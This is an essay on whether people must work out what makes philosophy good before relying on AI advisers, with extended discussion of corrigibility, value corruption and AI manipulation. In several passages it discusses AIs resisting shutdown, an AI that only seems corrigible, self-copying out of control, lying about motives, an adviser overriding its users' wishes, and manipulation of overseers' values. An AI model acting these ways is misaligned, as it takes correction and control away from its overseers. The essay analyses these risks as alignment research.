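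### A method is already inside every procedure

Suppose the council tells its adviser to reflect on population ethics for the equivalent of a thousand years. The adviser still needs a method for reflecting. A common one is reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together.

If more total well-being is always better, then a vast population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller, flourishing one. Many people find this unacceptable, and in reflective equilibrium their reaction counts against the principle. A philosopher who thinks that people cannot really imagine such large numbers might keep the principle and dismiss the reaction. The council could get opposite settlement rules from these two methods, even if everyone agreed on the facts and had the same intuitions.

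Anthony DiGiovanni, a critic of reflective equilibrium, suspects it could be a mistake to build the method into the definition of the human-like philosophy that people want from AIs. He recommends critiques of the method by Singer and McMahan. If those critiques are right, an AI that reflected in the usual human way would repeat a human error.

According to a commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, a powerful mind can have almost any final goals, so its designers need some way to give it the ones they want. The commenter suggested that the same may be true of its decision theory and the beliefs it holds before seeing any evidence. If so, what people call good philosophy depends partly on choices that intelligence does not determine, and an AI won't make those choices as people would like unless someone ensures that it does.

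This is also a problem for the research-first position, because if every procedure assumes a method, so does research on metaphilosophy. Another participant in the same discussion pointed out that people who tried to solve metaphilosophy first "would have the same problem" as people who work on philosophy directly. This participant was happy to start with an informal theory that an answer is good if it seems intuitive, consistent and parsimonious after enough reflection. Someone objected that intuitions vary, which is one reason philosophers tend not to converge.

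People have improved scientific methods, so this regress objection can't be right in its most extreme form. That form implies that nobody could improve any method of reasoning, since they would always have to use an unproven method to do it.

Better philosophy seems to require metaphilosophy, which seems to require a theory of what people ought to do and believe, and that theory requires philosophy. One commenter in the thread proposed that improvement is still possible by using earlier versions of each theory to build later ones, as programmers do with compilers, which are programs that translate code into instructions a machine can run. Programmers write the first compiler for a new language in an older one. They can then write a better compiler in the new language, translate it with the first, and use the result to translate the next.

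The council might start with rough rules, such as checking arguments for contradictions and hearing the best opponent of each view. By following these rules, it might find that it gives too much weight to intuitions about huge numbers. After correcting for that, it might notice that its way of choosing opponents was also biased.

A bias in the council's first method could survive if the council judged every new method by an old one that shared the bias. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a similar problem with compilers. A doctored compiler can detect when it is translating another compiler and insert the same tampering into the new one, so a programmer can write a clean new version and still end up with a compromised program. Programmers can expose the tampering with an unrelated compiler, but philosophers would have more trouble finding an unrelated way of doing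 philosophy, since they have mostly learned from one another.

This bootstrapping reply answers the regress objection, but it also helps supporters of deferral. They can ask why people who may begin with an unproven method and improve it as they go shouldn't do so with an AI. Supporters of doing the research first can answer that people working at their own pace have time to look back after each round. If the adviser went through a thousand rounds in a week, the council might receive a conclusion it could no longer connect to anything it used to believe. This risk is a reason to go slowly and keep a record of each step, and the council could do both with an AI's help.

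### Recognising good philosophy

In a 2024 post, Dai compared AI that might become excellent at science while remaining bad at philosophy to the image generators of the time, which could produce beautiful landscapes but often drew hands with four or six fingers. Good examples of hands were scarce in the training data, and he thinks good examples of philosophy are too. But people understand how hands work, can take more photographs of them, and can easily see that a hand with six fingers is wrong, so developers get quick feedback. Philosophy has none of these advantages. Dai later added that generated hands had become much better, as one would expect when failures are so easy to see.

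One commenter suspected that the landscapes were just as bad as the hands but that people didn't notice. An acquaintance who draws had told the commenter that artists can fudge most parts of a picture, but not hands or faces. Dai was not convinced, because no human artist who could paint such landscapes would get the number of fingers wrong. Still, unnoticed flaws are a better analogy for the danger in philosophy than obvious ones, because an adviser's report on population ethics might be fluent and attractive but contain errors that nobody on the council is equipped to notice.

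Dai's evidence that people are bad at recognising good philosophy is the popularity of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor has filled the closed box only if it expected the player to leave the open one. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. On average, a player who takes only the closed box gets

0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

and a player who takes both gets

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

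Taking one box has the higher average payoff whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Those who take both boxes accept the arithmetic but think it is the wrong basis for choosing, since the choice can't change what is already in the closed box.

In 2020 PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, surveyed 1,785 philosophers. According to its *Survey Results*, 714 of them skipped Newcomb's problem or didn't know it well enough to answer. Of the other 1,071, 39% accepted or leaned toward taking both boxes, 31% favoured taking one, and about 31% gave some other answer. Specialists favour two boxes much more strongly. In *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a post that breaks down the answers by field, 73% of 48 decision theorists favoured two boxes and 21% one. The general public may lean the other way. In 1974, 74% of the 652 *Scientific American* readers who sent in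 answers said they would take one box.

These figures don't show which answer is right. If one-boxing is right, as Dai thinks, the specialists do worse than their colleagues. If the specialists are right, Dai has failed to recognise good philosophy in his own example. Provided there is a right answer, at least three in ten of the philosophers who answered have missed it, so the council can't settle such questions by asking a philosopher it happens to trust. The disagreement is weaker evidence that people would fail to recognise a decisive argument, because perhaps nobody has found one yet.

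Newcomb's problem is also unusually divisive. In the same survey, 80% accepted or leaned toward the view that an external world exists and people can know about it. But the questions that matter to the council look more like Newcomb's problem. Of those who answered a PhilPapers question about which kinds of being are conscious, 39% included some future AI systems and 27% rejected or leaned against them. No theory of right action had majority support. Virtue ethics had the most, at 37%, and some philosophers endorsed more than one theory.

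Professional incentives may make it harder to judge from the literature which arguments are sound. Dai suspected that philosophers don't try hard enough to find flaws in their own ideas. A former philosophy graduate student replied in the 2023 discussion that being dogmatic helped candidates look impressive on the job market. One professor had a cynical theory that authors should leave an interesting flaw in their papers unmentioned, because a reviewer who noticed it would see an easy paper to write in response and so be more likely to recommend publication. We can't tell from an anecdote how common this practice is, but it gives the council a reason not to treat publication as a guarantee of quality.

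The critic who raised economic policy thought people would easily notice if their AIs were incompetent at philosophy and would then refuse to hand them power, just as nobody would employ an AI as a mathematician if it were bad at mathematics. This argument is reassuring only if the incompetence is obvious. Failed proofs reveal that an AI is bad at mathematics, but bad philosophy can look fine to everyone who reads it. The critic granted that difficulty of evaluation was the more plausible worry. Dai said he was quite uncertain about many of the critic's questions, which he said "leaves a lot of room for risk".

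Even an AI that had learned to do philosophy well might not help. Dai asks how its users would know what to request, such as which philosophers to emulate. If the council told its adviser to reason like a leading decision theorist, the adviser would probably favor two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

### Whether the standard has to come first

A standard for judging philosophy is itself a piece of philosophy, so people who can't recognise good philosophy may not recognise a good standard either. Dai admits that many people might not recognise a correct solution to metaphilosophy, but he thinks there is at least a chance that many would find it obviously right, especially if it didn't have to compete with wrong solutions that had arrived earlier. In a discussion of how society could get onto a path to a good future, he thought it would take a breakthrough that showed the right way to deliberate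 about values and was convincing enough for everyone to agree with it, though he invited other ideas.

The worse people are at recognising good philosophy, the more they need a standard and the less likely they are to agree on one. Dai's case is strongest if people can't judge thousands of conclusions but can judge one theory after years of scrutiny. This is quite possible. A logician can study the rules of a proof-checking program once and then trust it with proofs too long for anyone to read. Philosophers could similarly test a proposed standard on many old arguments before applying it to new ones.

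Philosophers are far from agreeing on their methods. In the PhilPapers survey, 49% counted intuition-based philosophy among the most useful or important methods, while 29% rejected it or leaned against it. For experimental philosophy, which studies people's intuitions with the methods of social science, 33% were in favour and 36% against. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai judges from fields such as meta-ethics and the philosophy of mathematics that solving metaphilosophy may take at least several decades, and he doubts there will be enough time unless people pause AI development. Philosophers have not finished those fields either, so the comparison suggests a minimum time but no maximum.

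The council may need only a partial standard to avoid a permanent mistake. It might be enough to show that the adviser's recommendation depends on whether intuitions about huge populations count as evidence, and that nobody has settled whether they do.

But ignoring the adviser would not make the council safe. Its members have no proven method of their own, and many of the reasons to distrust the adviser's ethics also apply to theirs. If they pass the first-come rule on their own judgement, the result is just as permanent. Waiting for a standard protects them only if they also postpone the vote.

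## How competent must people be before their thinking is amplified?

The council's members would bring their own habits of reasoning to any work with the adviser. How good would those habits have to be at the start? In 2018 zhukeepa, a pseudonymous author on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, proposed a thought experiment in which someone presses a button and names a person, who becomes 10¹⁵ times more powerful. That person gains an unspecified mix of faster thinking, higher intelligence and greater resources, enough to overpower the rest of the world. Zhukeepa asked whether the person would avoid an irreversible catastrophe.

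If the whole increase went into speed, the person would do about 32 million years of thinking in one second. Even so, zhukeepa guessed that fewer than 100 of the roughly 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, or fewer than one in 76 million, would have a better than even chance of avoiding catastrophe, and that there might be fewer than ten such people or none. Zhukeepa held this view weakly and had not thought much about the number.

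Some of the feared catastrophes are sudden, such as a genocide, or a superintelligence that the person builds without appreciating the risks. The author called the ability to avoid such failures "metaphilosophical competence", but agreed with a reader's suggestion that it was a combination of rationality and philosophical competence. The reader doubted that these always go together. Someone might discover how to do philosophy well but be unable to do it, or might know what was rational but not be moved to act on it, like a robot whose philosophy module is connected only to a speaker.

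Other people gave very different answers. One thought no human brain would be safe at that scale. Another also put the number at zero, because anyone would go mad from solitude, but added that about 90% of adults would be good at achieving their goals if something kept them stable. Those goals might include a permanent dictatorship, so this figure does not measure what zhukeepa was asking about.

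### Epistemic pits

The slower danger is an epistemic pit, a set of beliefs that people cannot escape through their own reflection, or can escape only after an extremely long time. In zhukeepa's example, the button amplifies a religious leader, and the world more likely than not stays religious forever. The leader might spend millions of years refining the theology and treat each new doubt as a temptation to resist. Someone with permanent control over the world also has little reason to take unfamiliar views seriously. zhukeepa suspected that humanity had avoided any obvious permanent pit only because no single ideology had dominated the world.

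The example assumes that the religion is false. A believer would say that the world had found the truth and sensibly kept it. One commenter made this a general objection, asking how anyone could tell the difference from inside, since people also hold on to correct conclusions for a very long time. The commenter gave the example of someone who went back to 1600 to argue against slavery. She would fail to persuade people, and proof that later generations agreed with her would only convince her listeners that those generations had degenerated. Another participant replied that slavery was a moral error, not an epistemic one, so the commenter changed the example to the belief that the Earth is 6,000 years old.

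Zhukeepa thought humanity was probably in several pits already, and replied that it would be great to have metaphilosophical principles for telling pits apart from correct conclusions. The reply implies that nobody has such principles yet, but the idea of a pit can still be useful without them. Geologists are as settled in their view of the Earth's age as any young-Earth creationist, but they got it by measuring radioactive decay in rocks, and different measurements would have given them a different age. The leader who treats every doubt as a temptation would believe the same thing whatever the evidence.

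No measurement can do this for the value of a fuller galaxy. If several groups reflected on it separately and disagreed, the council would at least know not to trust any one of them too much. Agreement would again be weaker evidence if the groups shared biases, and whether long reflection makes people converge at all is still an open question.

### Could one person do as well as humanity?

The main critic in the discussion asked why an amplified person couldn't make the same progress in metaphilosophy that everyone else would make without the button. zhukeepa at first conceded that if about 100 people passed the bar, amplifying the hundredth would probably be better than leaving the world as it was, because the world's prospects without amplification also looked poor. zhukeepa's main reason to wait was that metaphilosophy might improve in the meantime, so the person eventually amplified would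 start out more competent. When the critic asked about the thousandth person, zhukeepa predicted an epistemic pit.

The critic then asked how humanity recovers from its own bad thinking. Perhaps most people can't invent better ways of thinking but can recognise and adopt them. Perhaps they can't recognise them either, but better ideas spread anyway because the people who hold them are more successful. Or perhaps mistakes die with the people who made them, and children start with fewer. The critic thought that whichever explanation is right, more than 10% of people would endorse that process and use their new power accordingly. They might let groups with different views compete, or give the next generation a safe upbringing and then hand over power to it.

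A later, simpler argument was that more than 1% of people must be safe to amplify, because more than 1% would, if amplified, just have the world continue its current deliberation. They would probably improve on the present, since they would also take easy opportunities such as preventing nuclear war. One per cent of the 2018 population was 76 million people, whereas zhukeepa's upper figure was 100.

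The argument works only if today's deliberation is more likely than not to avoid catastrophe. If it isn't, those 76 million people fail the test along with everyone else, even though amplifying one of them would leave the world no worse off. The critic's argument is therefore compelling to anyone who thinks humanity would be fine without the button. It is weaker against zhukeepa, who was pessimistic about humanity either way.

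The amplified person's restraint also has to last. Suppose that a woman who means to leave the world alone has a 0.1% chance each year of changing her mind and permanently imposing some mistaken view. The chance that she has not done so after a thousand years is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

She would do better to give the power up early. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* similarly advises AI researchers who might gain this kind of influence to pass the choice to a good decision process instead of working out for themselves what the long-term future should look like, and not to rush once the immediate danger is over. Designing an ideal process would take a lot of philosophy, but the critic's argument requires only handing power back to the institutions that had it last week, which would take much less.

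### Starting competence and the problem of choosing

Zhukeepa replied to the critic that an amplified person who made enough progress would make progress as good as humanity's, but that few people had a strong enough base to start from. In *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, a guide to Christiano's approach that he endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, zhukeepa suggests that there may be a threshold of rationality above which people would end up with only correct conclusions if they thought for long enough and nobody was trying to mislead them.

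If there is a competence threshold, more time to think would help people above it and harm people below it. Suppose two people each start with ten serious mistakes. The first person's habits reduce that number by 10% in each round of reflection, and the second person's increase it by 10%. After one round they have nine mistakes and eleven, and an observer could hardly tell them apart. After fifty rounds the first almost certainly has none left, and the second has more than a thousand. Nobody knows whether human reasoning behaves like this.

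The critic could answer that an amplified person might begin by improving her habits. Zhukeepa also considered this, and thought it might be enough for someone to work only on becoming more competent at first. But before she had finished, she might have to take irreversible steps to deal with a nuclear threat or an engineered virus. This worry applies better to a government with a powerful AI and equally powerful rivals than to the person in the thought experiment, who can overpower everyone and could do her thinking before anyone launched a missile.

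Another participant observed that ordinary progress in metaphilosophy, though slow and prone to reversals, has a record of working, whereas nobody has tried amplifying a person. But for nearly all of the period that record covers, nobody could have ruined the whole future. The record therefore shows that people can correct mistakes they survive, but it is little evidence of whether they would avoid permanent ones.

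The same participant thought the hard part might be judging who has a good enough start, which already takes a good deal of metaphilosophical competence. The critic's 1% makes this problem easier than zhukeepa's 100 people do, but does not remove it. Suppose the council has a test that gives the right verdict on nine people out of ten, whether they are safe or unsafe. If 1% of people are safe, then among those who pass, the proportion who really are safe is

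(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8%

If only 100 people in the world can safely have their thinking amplified, that is about one person in 80 million. A test that could identify them would have to be far better than any that psychologists or philosophers have.

Zhukeepa's FAQ describes "epistemically corrigible" people, who care deeply about the truth, know they have blind spots, look for ways to remove them, and take strange ideas seriously. An interviewer could look for these traits. But the description also requires that their beliefs become more accurate over time, and in population ethics, only someone who already knew the right answers could check that. In practice, nobody is likely to test the people whose thinking is amplified. People usually get great power by seeking it or by being in the right company at the right time, and neither is evidence of competence in philosophy.

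### Would a warning help?

One person who answered zhukeepa's question said the number of safe people would depend heavily on how the amplification worked. They gave two examples of what could matter. One was whether people had heard a five-minute lecture on the dangers of locking in their values. The other was whether the more prominent button on the universe's control panel was for finding out what they would think after more reflection or for turning everything into their favourite thing.

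Zhukeepa did not expect the lecture to help much, and noted that people had already tried five-minute lectures on the dangers of building superintelligence. Zhukeepa also thought that most of those who pressed the reflection button would still end up in a pit without realising it.

The comparison with superintelligence is not very close. AI developers who hear such a lecture also hear from investors, and may believe that a rival will build the system if they don't. The person in the thought experiment has no rivals and loses almost nothing by waiting a century, so a warning against haste could work much better on her. A warning about pits would help less, because someone in a pit believes that she has already reflected enough. The religious leader could listen carefully to the lecture, agree that locking in a false creed would be terrible, and still lock in their own because they believe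 it is true.

Advice on procedure might be more useful than a warning about error. A person can follow the instruction "keep your critics alive, free and able to reach you" without recognising which of her beliefs are wrong, though she would still have to want to follow it.

### Failing by one's own values

The commenter who was optimistic about 90% of adults meant that they would succeed by their own values. They would think more, learn more and settle on goals that might be terrible for humanity but would not be a catastrophe for them. Zhukeepa thought they could fail even by their own values and never notice. In zhukeepa's view, a religious person relies on consistent reasoning in everyday life, so after ideal reflection he would want true beliefs and would become an atheist. But zhukeepa would not trust him to get there just by reflecting.

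Zhukeepa and the commenter meant different things by a person's values on reflection. Zhukeepa meant what someone would value after escaping every pit and then thinking for a long time about what mattered to her. The commenter had a looser idea. Almost anyone might fail the strict standard, while a loose enough one would count whatever values a person ended up with as success.

Two members of the council might both support the first-come settlement rule, one because she believes that digital minds cannot suffer, and the other because his country has the fastest ships and he doesn't care what happens to anyone else. A better theory of philosophical reasoning might change her vote but could leave his unchanged, and his colleagues would have to veto the rule rather than try to persuade him. Metaphilosophy mainly helps with philosophical mistakes like hers, but the thought experiment counts both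 kinds of failure together.

In real people the two are hard to separate. Zhukeepa described someone who is selfish because he expects everyone else to be. He treats people badly, they respond in kind, and he concludes that he was right. If he saw this pattern, he might stop being selfish, but he won't look for it if he is sure his values can't change. Later regret is also a poor test. One commenter pointed out that someone who altered her own mind until she cared only about making paperclips would be pleased with her decision.

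In a later discussion, another commenter argued that for a good outcome, someone in control of a superintelligent AI would only have to want to help people slightly more than to harm them, because they could ask the AI for ways to make the world better and choose among them. The commenter added that even the most powerful rulers in history had to worry about losing power and dying painfully, and a person without those fears might turn out kinder than any of them. This is a plausible reason to worry less about bad values. But being kind wouldn't be enough to decide whether a galaxy with more people is better than one with happier people.

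### From one person to many

The button in zhukeepa's thought experiment takes AI out of the problem. The amplified person has no adviser that might misunderstand her or pursue its own aims, so if she ruins the future, the fault lies in her reasoning or her values. The experiment therefore isolates human failings, which intent alignment would not fix. The number of people who would pass is much less useful, because nobody plans to amplify a single person by 10¹⁵. By contrast, the council's adviser, which does a year of staff work in an afternoon, speeds that work up about 500 times.

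A council also has members who can contradict one another. In a second exchange, on corrigible AI, zhukeepa argued that humanity improves its beliefs when good ideas reach reasonable people, some powerful people listen to them, other powerful people listen to those, and everyone else roughly copies the powerful. AI could break this chain by giving overwhelming power to a group that ignores reasonable people. A critic asked why people who are competent enough to make progress today would stop being so once they had AI assistants, and whether the same thing could happen without AI. Zhukeepa agreed that it could if one ideology gained decisive control, and was much more optimistic about a world where that didn't happen. On this account, much of the danger comes from concentrated power, and the council could reduce it without any progress in metaphilosophy by making sure that no faction controls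 the adviser.

Gradual amplification would also give people a chance to notice trouble. If each generation were only somewhat more capable than the last, the older generation could still question the newer one and object. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* advocates enhancing human brains to create many people seven standard deviations above average, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance, so that they can solve philosophical problems that people alive today could not solve in the few decades available. But intelligence alone might not keep them from getting stuck in mistaken ideas. Isaac Newton, for example, spent years on alchemy and biblical prophecy.

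An AI adviser has dispositions of its own. Zhukeepa's FAQ acknowledges that an assistant might accidentally lead its user to a drastic conclusion using only reasoning the user approved of, and suggests that more rational users would be harder to lead astray this way. The adviser might also be better at philosophy than the council. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* points out that humans are not very competent at strategy or philosophy, so an AI competent at both could see reasons not to defer to them. An adviser that noticed the council was in a pit might tell its members, keep quiet because they had not asked, or try to get them out against their will.

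## The case for leaving philosophy to corrigible AI assistance

Supporters of deferral want an adviser that tells the council about its mistakes and lets the members decide what to do. They think developers can build one without first working out what makes philosophy good. Their argument has four premises. A corrigible AI keeps options open, because its overseers can stop it, change it and undo its work. People who keep their options open can correct their early mistakes. Better tools, including better AI, will make the philosophical questions easier. And since people with those tools can take over the hard questions later, people today only need to get the next few steps right.

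On both views, the council should postpone the vote on who may settle the galaxy rather than pass a permanent rule just because the adviser recommends it. The two sides disagree about what the council should do in the meantime, and in particular whether it can safely think the problem through with an AI whose philosophy nobody knows how to check.

### Why an imperfect adviser might be good enough

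Paul Christiano, who helped design iterated amplification and debate, defended the first premise in *Corrigibility* (2017). He wanted an AI that would keep its overseers informed and in control, help him clarify his preferences, and make sure that later systems did all of this too.

Christiano's main claim was that an AI which is nearly right in these ways will tend to become more so. Suppose the adviser has a slightly wrong idea of what the council wants. If it just pursued that idea, it would have a reason to build the error into any successor it designed. A corrigible adviser knows that its idea is rough and that the council would prefer a better one, so it helps the members improve it. Christiano called this a "broad basin of attraction", like a valley where a ball released from many points rolls to the same place. He concluded that developers only have to get close enough, and don't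 need an AI that exactly shares humanity's values or philosophical views.

He also thought that getting close enough would be fairly easy. An AI doesn't need to understand people in much detail to predict that they want it to turn off when they press the off button, or that they don't want it to lie to them. An adviser that accepted correction only because it believed it shared the council's long-term goals would be much more fragile. If it came to disagree even slightly with the members about population ethics, it would have a reason to work against them.

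Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, worried that an AI might seem corrigible while it was less capable than people, then behave in extreme ways when it reconsidered the same principle with greater intelligence. Christiano expected corrigibility to shape how the AI reasoned, rather than being a principle it would examine. But he granted that an AI that had learned to be corrigible could still fail in unfamiliar situations, and that corrigibility was not enough protection against this.

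According to *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, the basin is essentially an abstract description of how engineers improve a design by testing it, understanding the problems and fixing them. If so, an AI in the basin is corrected only for faults that engineers can notice. They would notice an adviser that ignored an order to stop, but they might never notice one that gave too little weight to intuitions about huge populations. A council that saw nothing wrong with its advice would not ask for a correction.

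Researchers also have little evidence about how corrigibility would work as an AI's main goal. Max Harms, an alignment researcher, thinks developers should make corrigibility an AI's only goal, because other goals, such as making the world good, give it reasons to resist shutdown. In an interview with Wiblin, he said that essentially no empirical work, such as benchmarks, training runs or papers, had followed his proposal.

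Even a perfectly corrigible adviser might not keep everyone's options open. Suppose the governments on the council agree to settle nothing for a century and ask an AI to enforce the agreement. If the AI obeys any one government, that government can end the agreement whenever it gets impatient. A commenter on Christiano's essay raised this problem in general terms, and a respondent suggested making such an AI answer to a judiciary. The council would then have to design the judiciary, which the respondent acknowledged would raise the same questions.

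### Taking the next few steps

Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but wrote his essay in a personal capacity, suggests that people could start by building AIs that avoid some of the most dangerous behaviour, such as killing everyone, copying themselves out of their developers' control and lying about their motives. People don't need sophisticated philosophy to see that these things are bad. These AIs could also do useful work that doesn't depend on a very human outlook.

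They would then use those AIs to work out how to handle the finer questions. The AIs might help build other AIs that reason more like humans, help scientists simulate human brains, or help people find ways to apply ordinary human judgement to problems that are now too complicated for it. Carlsmith would put a lot of conceptual research in the first stage, including the arguments developers need to show that a new kind of AI is safe, though he admits this is more controversial.

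He agrees with Dai that a good future probably requires right answers about consciousness, decision theory and the nature of ethics. But he denies that people have to find those answers now, or even be confident about how to find them. In his view, "we don't need to know the full path, or where it leads". He adds that people have always been in this position, and he doesn't think advanced AI changes that.

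Carlsmith also gives reasons to expect that many philosophical errors by AIs would do limited harm. An AI that is unsure can often ask. It may also not need very exact concepts. An adviser that merely avoids dishonesty, for example, needs a less exact concept of honesty than one that tries to be as honest as possible. And when it is unclear whether a concept applies to a strange case, the case often matters less. Someone who values life need not worry much about whether a self-copying pattern in a computer program counts as alive.

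This last point is reasonable when the odd cases are few, but digital minds could fill whole galaxies. If the council thinks there is a one in ten chance that they can suffer, and the settlers plan to create a trillion of them, it can't treat the question as minor just because the concept of suffering is unclear in borderline cases.

Carlsmith's historical comparison is also weaker for mistakes as lasting as the settlement rule, because earlier generations could not make such lasting mistakes. His order of work is safest if decisions that depend on the finer questions wait for the second stage.

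### Will better tools make the questions easier?

One philosopher who moved into AI safety expects an aligned AI to be a corrigible assistant with no philosophical views of its own that it wants to act on. Its strength would be mapping the possible positions. For any question, it might set out the competing views, explain why they exclude one another and why no others are possible, and give the strongest objections to each, with replies and counter-replies. A human philosopher can spend a career on one small part of such a map, and later philosophers can't fully trust the result because people make errors. The council could ask for a map of population ethics and see what each theory implies for the settlement rule.

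Dai replied that the map grows exponentially and nobody knows how much of it a given problem requires. Suppose every argument attracts five responses. The tenth level of the map then contains

5¹⁰ ≈ 9.8 million

arguments. A council member who read one a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 81 years to get through that level. The adviser could leave out the less promising lines, but choosing which ones to leave out takes the very judgement that the council doesn't know how to check. Philosophers who have read the same literature still reach different conclusions, and Dai expects that many people would be tempted to let the AI draw the conclusion for them.

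He is right that a map can't replace judgement, but even an incomplete one could be enough for the council's next step. The main theories of population ethics might disagree about how many people a galaxy should hold but all count against giving it permanently to whoever arrives first. If the map showed this, the members could reject that rule without choosing a theory.

In his exchange with Dai, Rohin Shah asked why the overseers and a corrigible AI couldn't solve metaphilosophy together, since anything people could do about it now should be easier with such help. Dai answered that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, and that if people have made little progress on it by the time AI reaches human level, the AI probably won't help much, especially compared with how much it speeds up technology.

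Technology has long advanced faster than philosophy, so Shah thought the relevant question was whether AI would make the gap grow faster. He saw no good argument that it would, and called this a crux. He expected AIs to be relatively good at technology and bad at philosophy, as people are. He thought the gap might, if anything, shrink, because humans are only just capable of philosophy and there may be more room to improve at it. Dai thought AI companies might well widen the gap by putting most of their money into technical skills, which are in greater demand.

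Even if AI sped up technology and philosophy equally, people would have less time to absorb new questions. Suppose technology raises ten hard philosophical questions a century and philosophers settle two of them. If both go a hundred times faster, unsettled questions accumulate at eight a year instead of eight a century. Each new technology brings no more unsolved questions than before, so by Shah's comparison, the situation is no worse. But the council's members still think at human speed, and they would have a year to absorb what used to arrive over a century.

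Shah admitted that he didn't have good arguments for his optimism, and he took it out of the opinion he was drafting for his newsletter. He did argue that over the past few centuries, philosophical progress seemed to have improved the world faster than technology had disrupted it. But he immediately acknowledged that if technology had corrupted our ancestors' values, we would have inherited the corrupted values and would not see that anything had gone wrong.

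### Does intent alignment already include good philosophy?

People might not need a separate plan for philosophy if an AI that sincerely tries to do what they want will learn to do philosophy well as part of the job. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Christiano treated alignment as a matter of motive, not knowledge or ability. An assistant who mistakenly buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned, because the assistant is trying to do what that person wants. Moral mistakes are compatible with alignment for the same reason. Christiano deliberately left "solving philosophy" out of the definition because he thought broader definitions included many problems that were much less urgent and probably needed very different techniques.

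In the discussion that followed, Dai disagreed about the urgency. He said that AIs with good motives might corrupt human values, and that this danger was about as great as the danger from AIs with bad motives. He put each risk above 20% if superhuman AI came fairly soon. Christiano guessed that work on value corruption was about a tenth as valuable as work on motives. One reason he gave was that people who care about the problem already have a rough idea of how to avoid it. In the extreme case, a person could live apart from the world and reflect at her own pace while an aligned AI looked after her resources, then take control of them when she was ready. His other reason was that most people don't care how their values change, and a better theory wouldn't make them care.

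Dai pointed out that about twenty researchers were working full time on AI motives at the time and none, as far as he knew, on value corruption. Christiano was happy with a ratio of about ten to one, which would have meant two researchers on value corruption. Elsewhere he agreed with Dai that corrigibility leaves some questions open, such as what an AI should do when its user has little idea how she wants her values to develop, but he gave those questions a much lower priority.

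A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* argued in 2023 that intent alignment covers the whole problem. If someone tells an AI to maximise ethical goodness, and it carries out plans that merely sound good to her or acts on its own poor guess about what she meant, it has not done what she intended and so is not aligned. An aligned AI that was bad at philosophy would try very hard to improve and would keep options open in the meantime. The commenter assumed some basic competence, but thought an AI capable of groundbreaking science would surely think of these two steps, and that people could tell it to take them if it didn't.

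This stretches the definition, since on Christiano's account an AI that sincerely tries to be good but misunderstands goodness is still aligned. The harder problem is that an AI may want to improve at philosophy and still not improve. If its standards are poor, it could think for a thousand years and only become more confident in its mistakes, like the religious leader in zhukeepa's thought experiment.

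Keeping options open can also require philosophy. In another exchange, Dai asked how an AI could identify irreversible, high-impact actions before it knew what its user valued. If the council waits a thousand years, the expansion of the universe will put some distant galaxies permanently out of reach, even though waiting looks cautious. Anyone who thinks a fuller universe is better will count that as a loss, but someone who cares about the average quality of life may not. Still, the commenter's advice is good for most decisions. The adviser doesn't need a theory of value to see that a rule nobody can repeal deserves more care than one that expires in ten years.

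In a 2024 discussion of how the difficulty of making AI safe might change over time, one participant distinguished weak from strong philosophical competence. Weak competence is the ability to reason well about complex empirical questions that nobody can test yet. Strong competence covers all philosophical questions, including those about the nature of ethics that seem to have no empirical basis. The adviser needs only weak competence to tell the council whether a planned AI would do something the members would call terrible once they understood it. Answering the question about the fuller galaxy probably requires strong competence.

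The participant expected AIs to have a good deal of weak competence by the time they approached strong superintelligence. It would be useful for many tasks, and developers could select for it using problems whose answers they knew but the AIs did not. Weak competence would also be enough to help design later AIs that are safe in the sense of trying to do what people want. The participant made no such claim about strong competence, or about AIs that would rule by their own judgement.

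If this is right, it supports Carlsmith's order of work well, because people could use AI to make the next generation of AI safe before anyone had settled what makes a future good. They would still need a way to get from weak competence to strong competence, and the participant was only somewhat optimistic that weak competence would lead to strong.

Another participant in the same discussion put the chance that superintelligence would be philosophically competent by default at "maybe 30 or 40%", assuming intent alignment had succeeded. The participant counted an AI as competent if it would not cause an existential catastrophe through bad philosophy, and "by default" meant that its developers had not tried hard to give it this ability in particular. Taken literally, the estimate implies a 60 to 70% chance that a well-meaning superintelligence built without such an effort would cause an existential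 catastrophe. At the time, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 27% chance that AI philosophical competence would be solved within five years of the arrival of AI with general human-level ability. The participant warned against relying on that figure because the question was so unlike most others on the site.

Both numbers are guesses, and neither comes from a model of how AIs learn philosophy. The 30 to 40% estimate is a reason not to trust the default, but supporters of deferral aren't quite proposing that. They could accept the estimate and reply that developers should make the effort, or that people with a corrigible AI would have time to notice its errors before they became catastrophic.

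### Manipulation cannot wait

Carlsmith makes an exception to his own plan for the question of what counts as manipulation. People may be able to postpone the ethics of space settlement until they have better AI, but not this question, because the AIs that help with the postponed work will already be in a position to manipulate them.

Everyone agrees that brainwashing is manipulative, but it is much less clear whether emotional appeals are. An AI that can predict how people will respond to each wording faces this question constantly. Suppose the adviser knows that the council will vote for a fuller galaxy if the report opens with the number of lives it would contain, and against it if the report opens with a description of one life barely worth living. Both openings are true, and the report has to start somewhere. The adviser could ask the members which they prefer, but how it asked would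 also influence their answer. Carlsmith adds that other cases may be too complicated for humans to understand, or may come up when there is no time to ask.

A critic argued to Christiano that corrigible behaviour could not exist if an AI could convince anyone of anything in a gentle, enjoyable hour-long conversation. Christiano answered that if asked whether he wanted his AI to make him value something without his knowledge, he would say no, however pleasant the conversation was. That answer rules out an adviser that sets out to change the members' values. It gives less guidance to an adviser that has no such aim but knows how each opening will affect the vote.

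Shah suggested that a corrigible AI could hold back questions that might corrupt its overseers until, with its help, they had worked out a theory of what corrupts values. Dai had objected that in a fast-moving world the AI might need to ask about many things, and that caution isn't enough for people who don't know what it requires. Shah's plan is workable for the settlement rule because that rule can wait. It is harder to apply to the AI's help with the theory, since the overseers would be developing the theory in conversation with the AI whose influence they were trying to understand.

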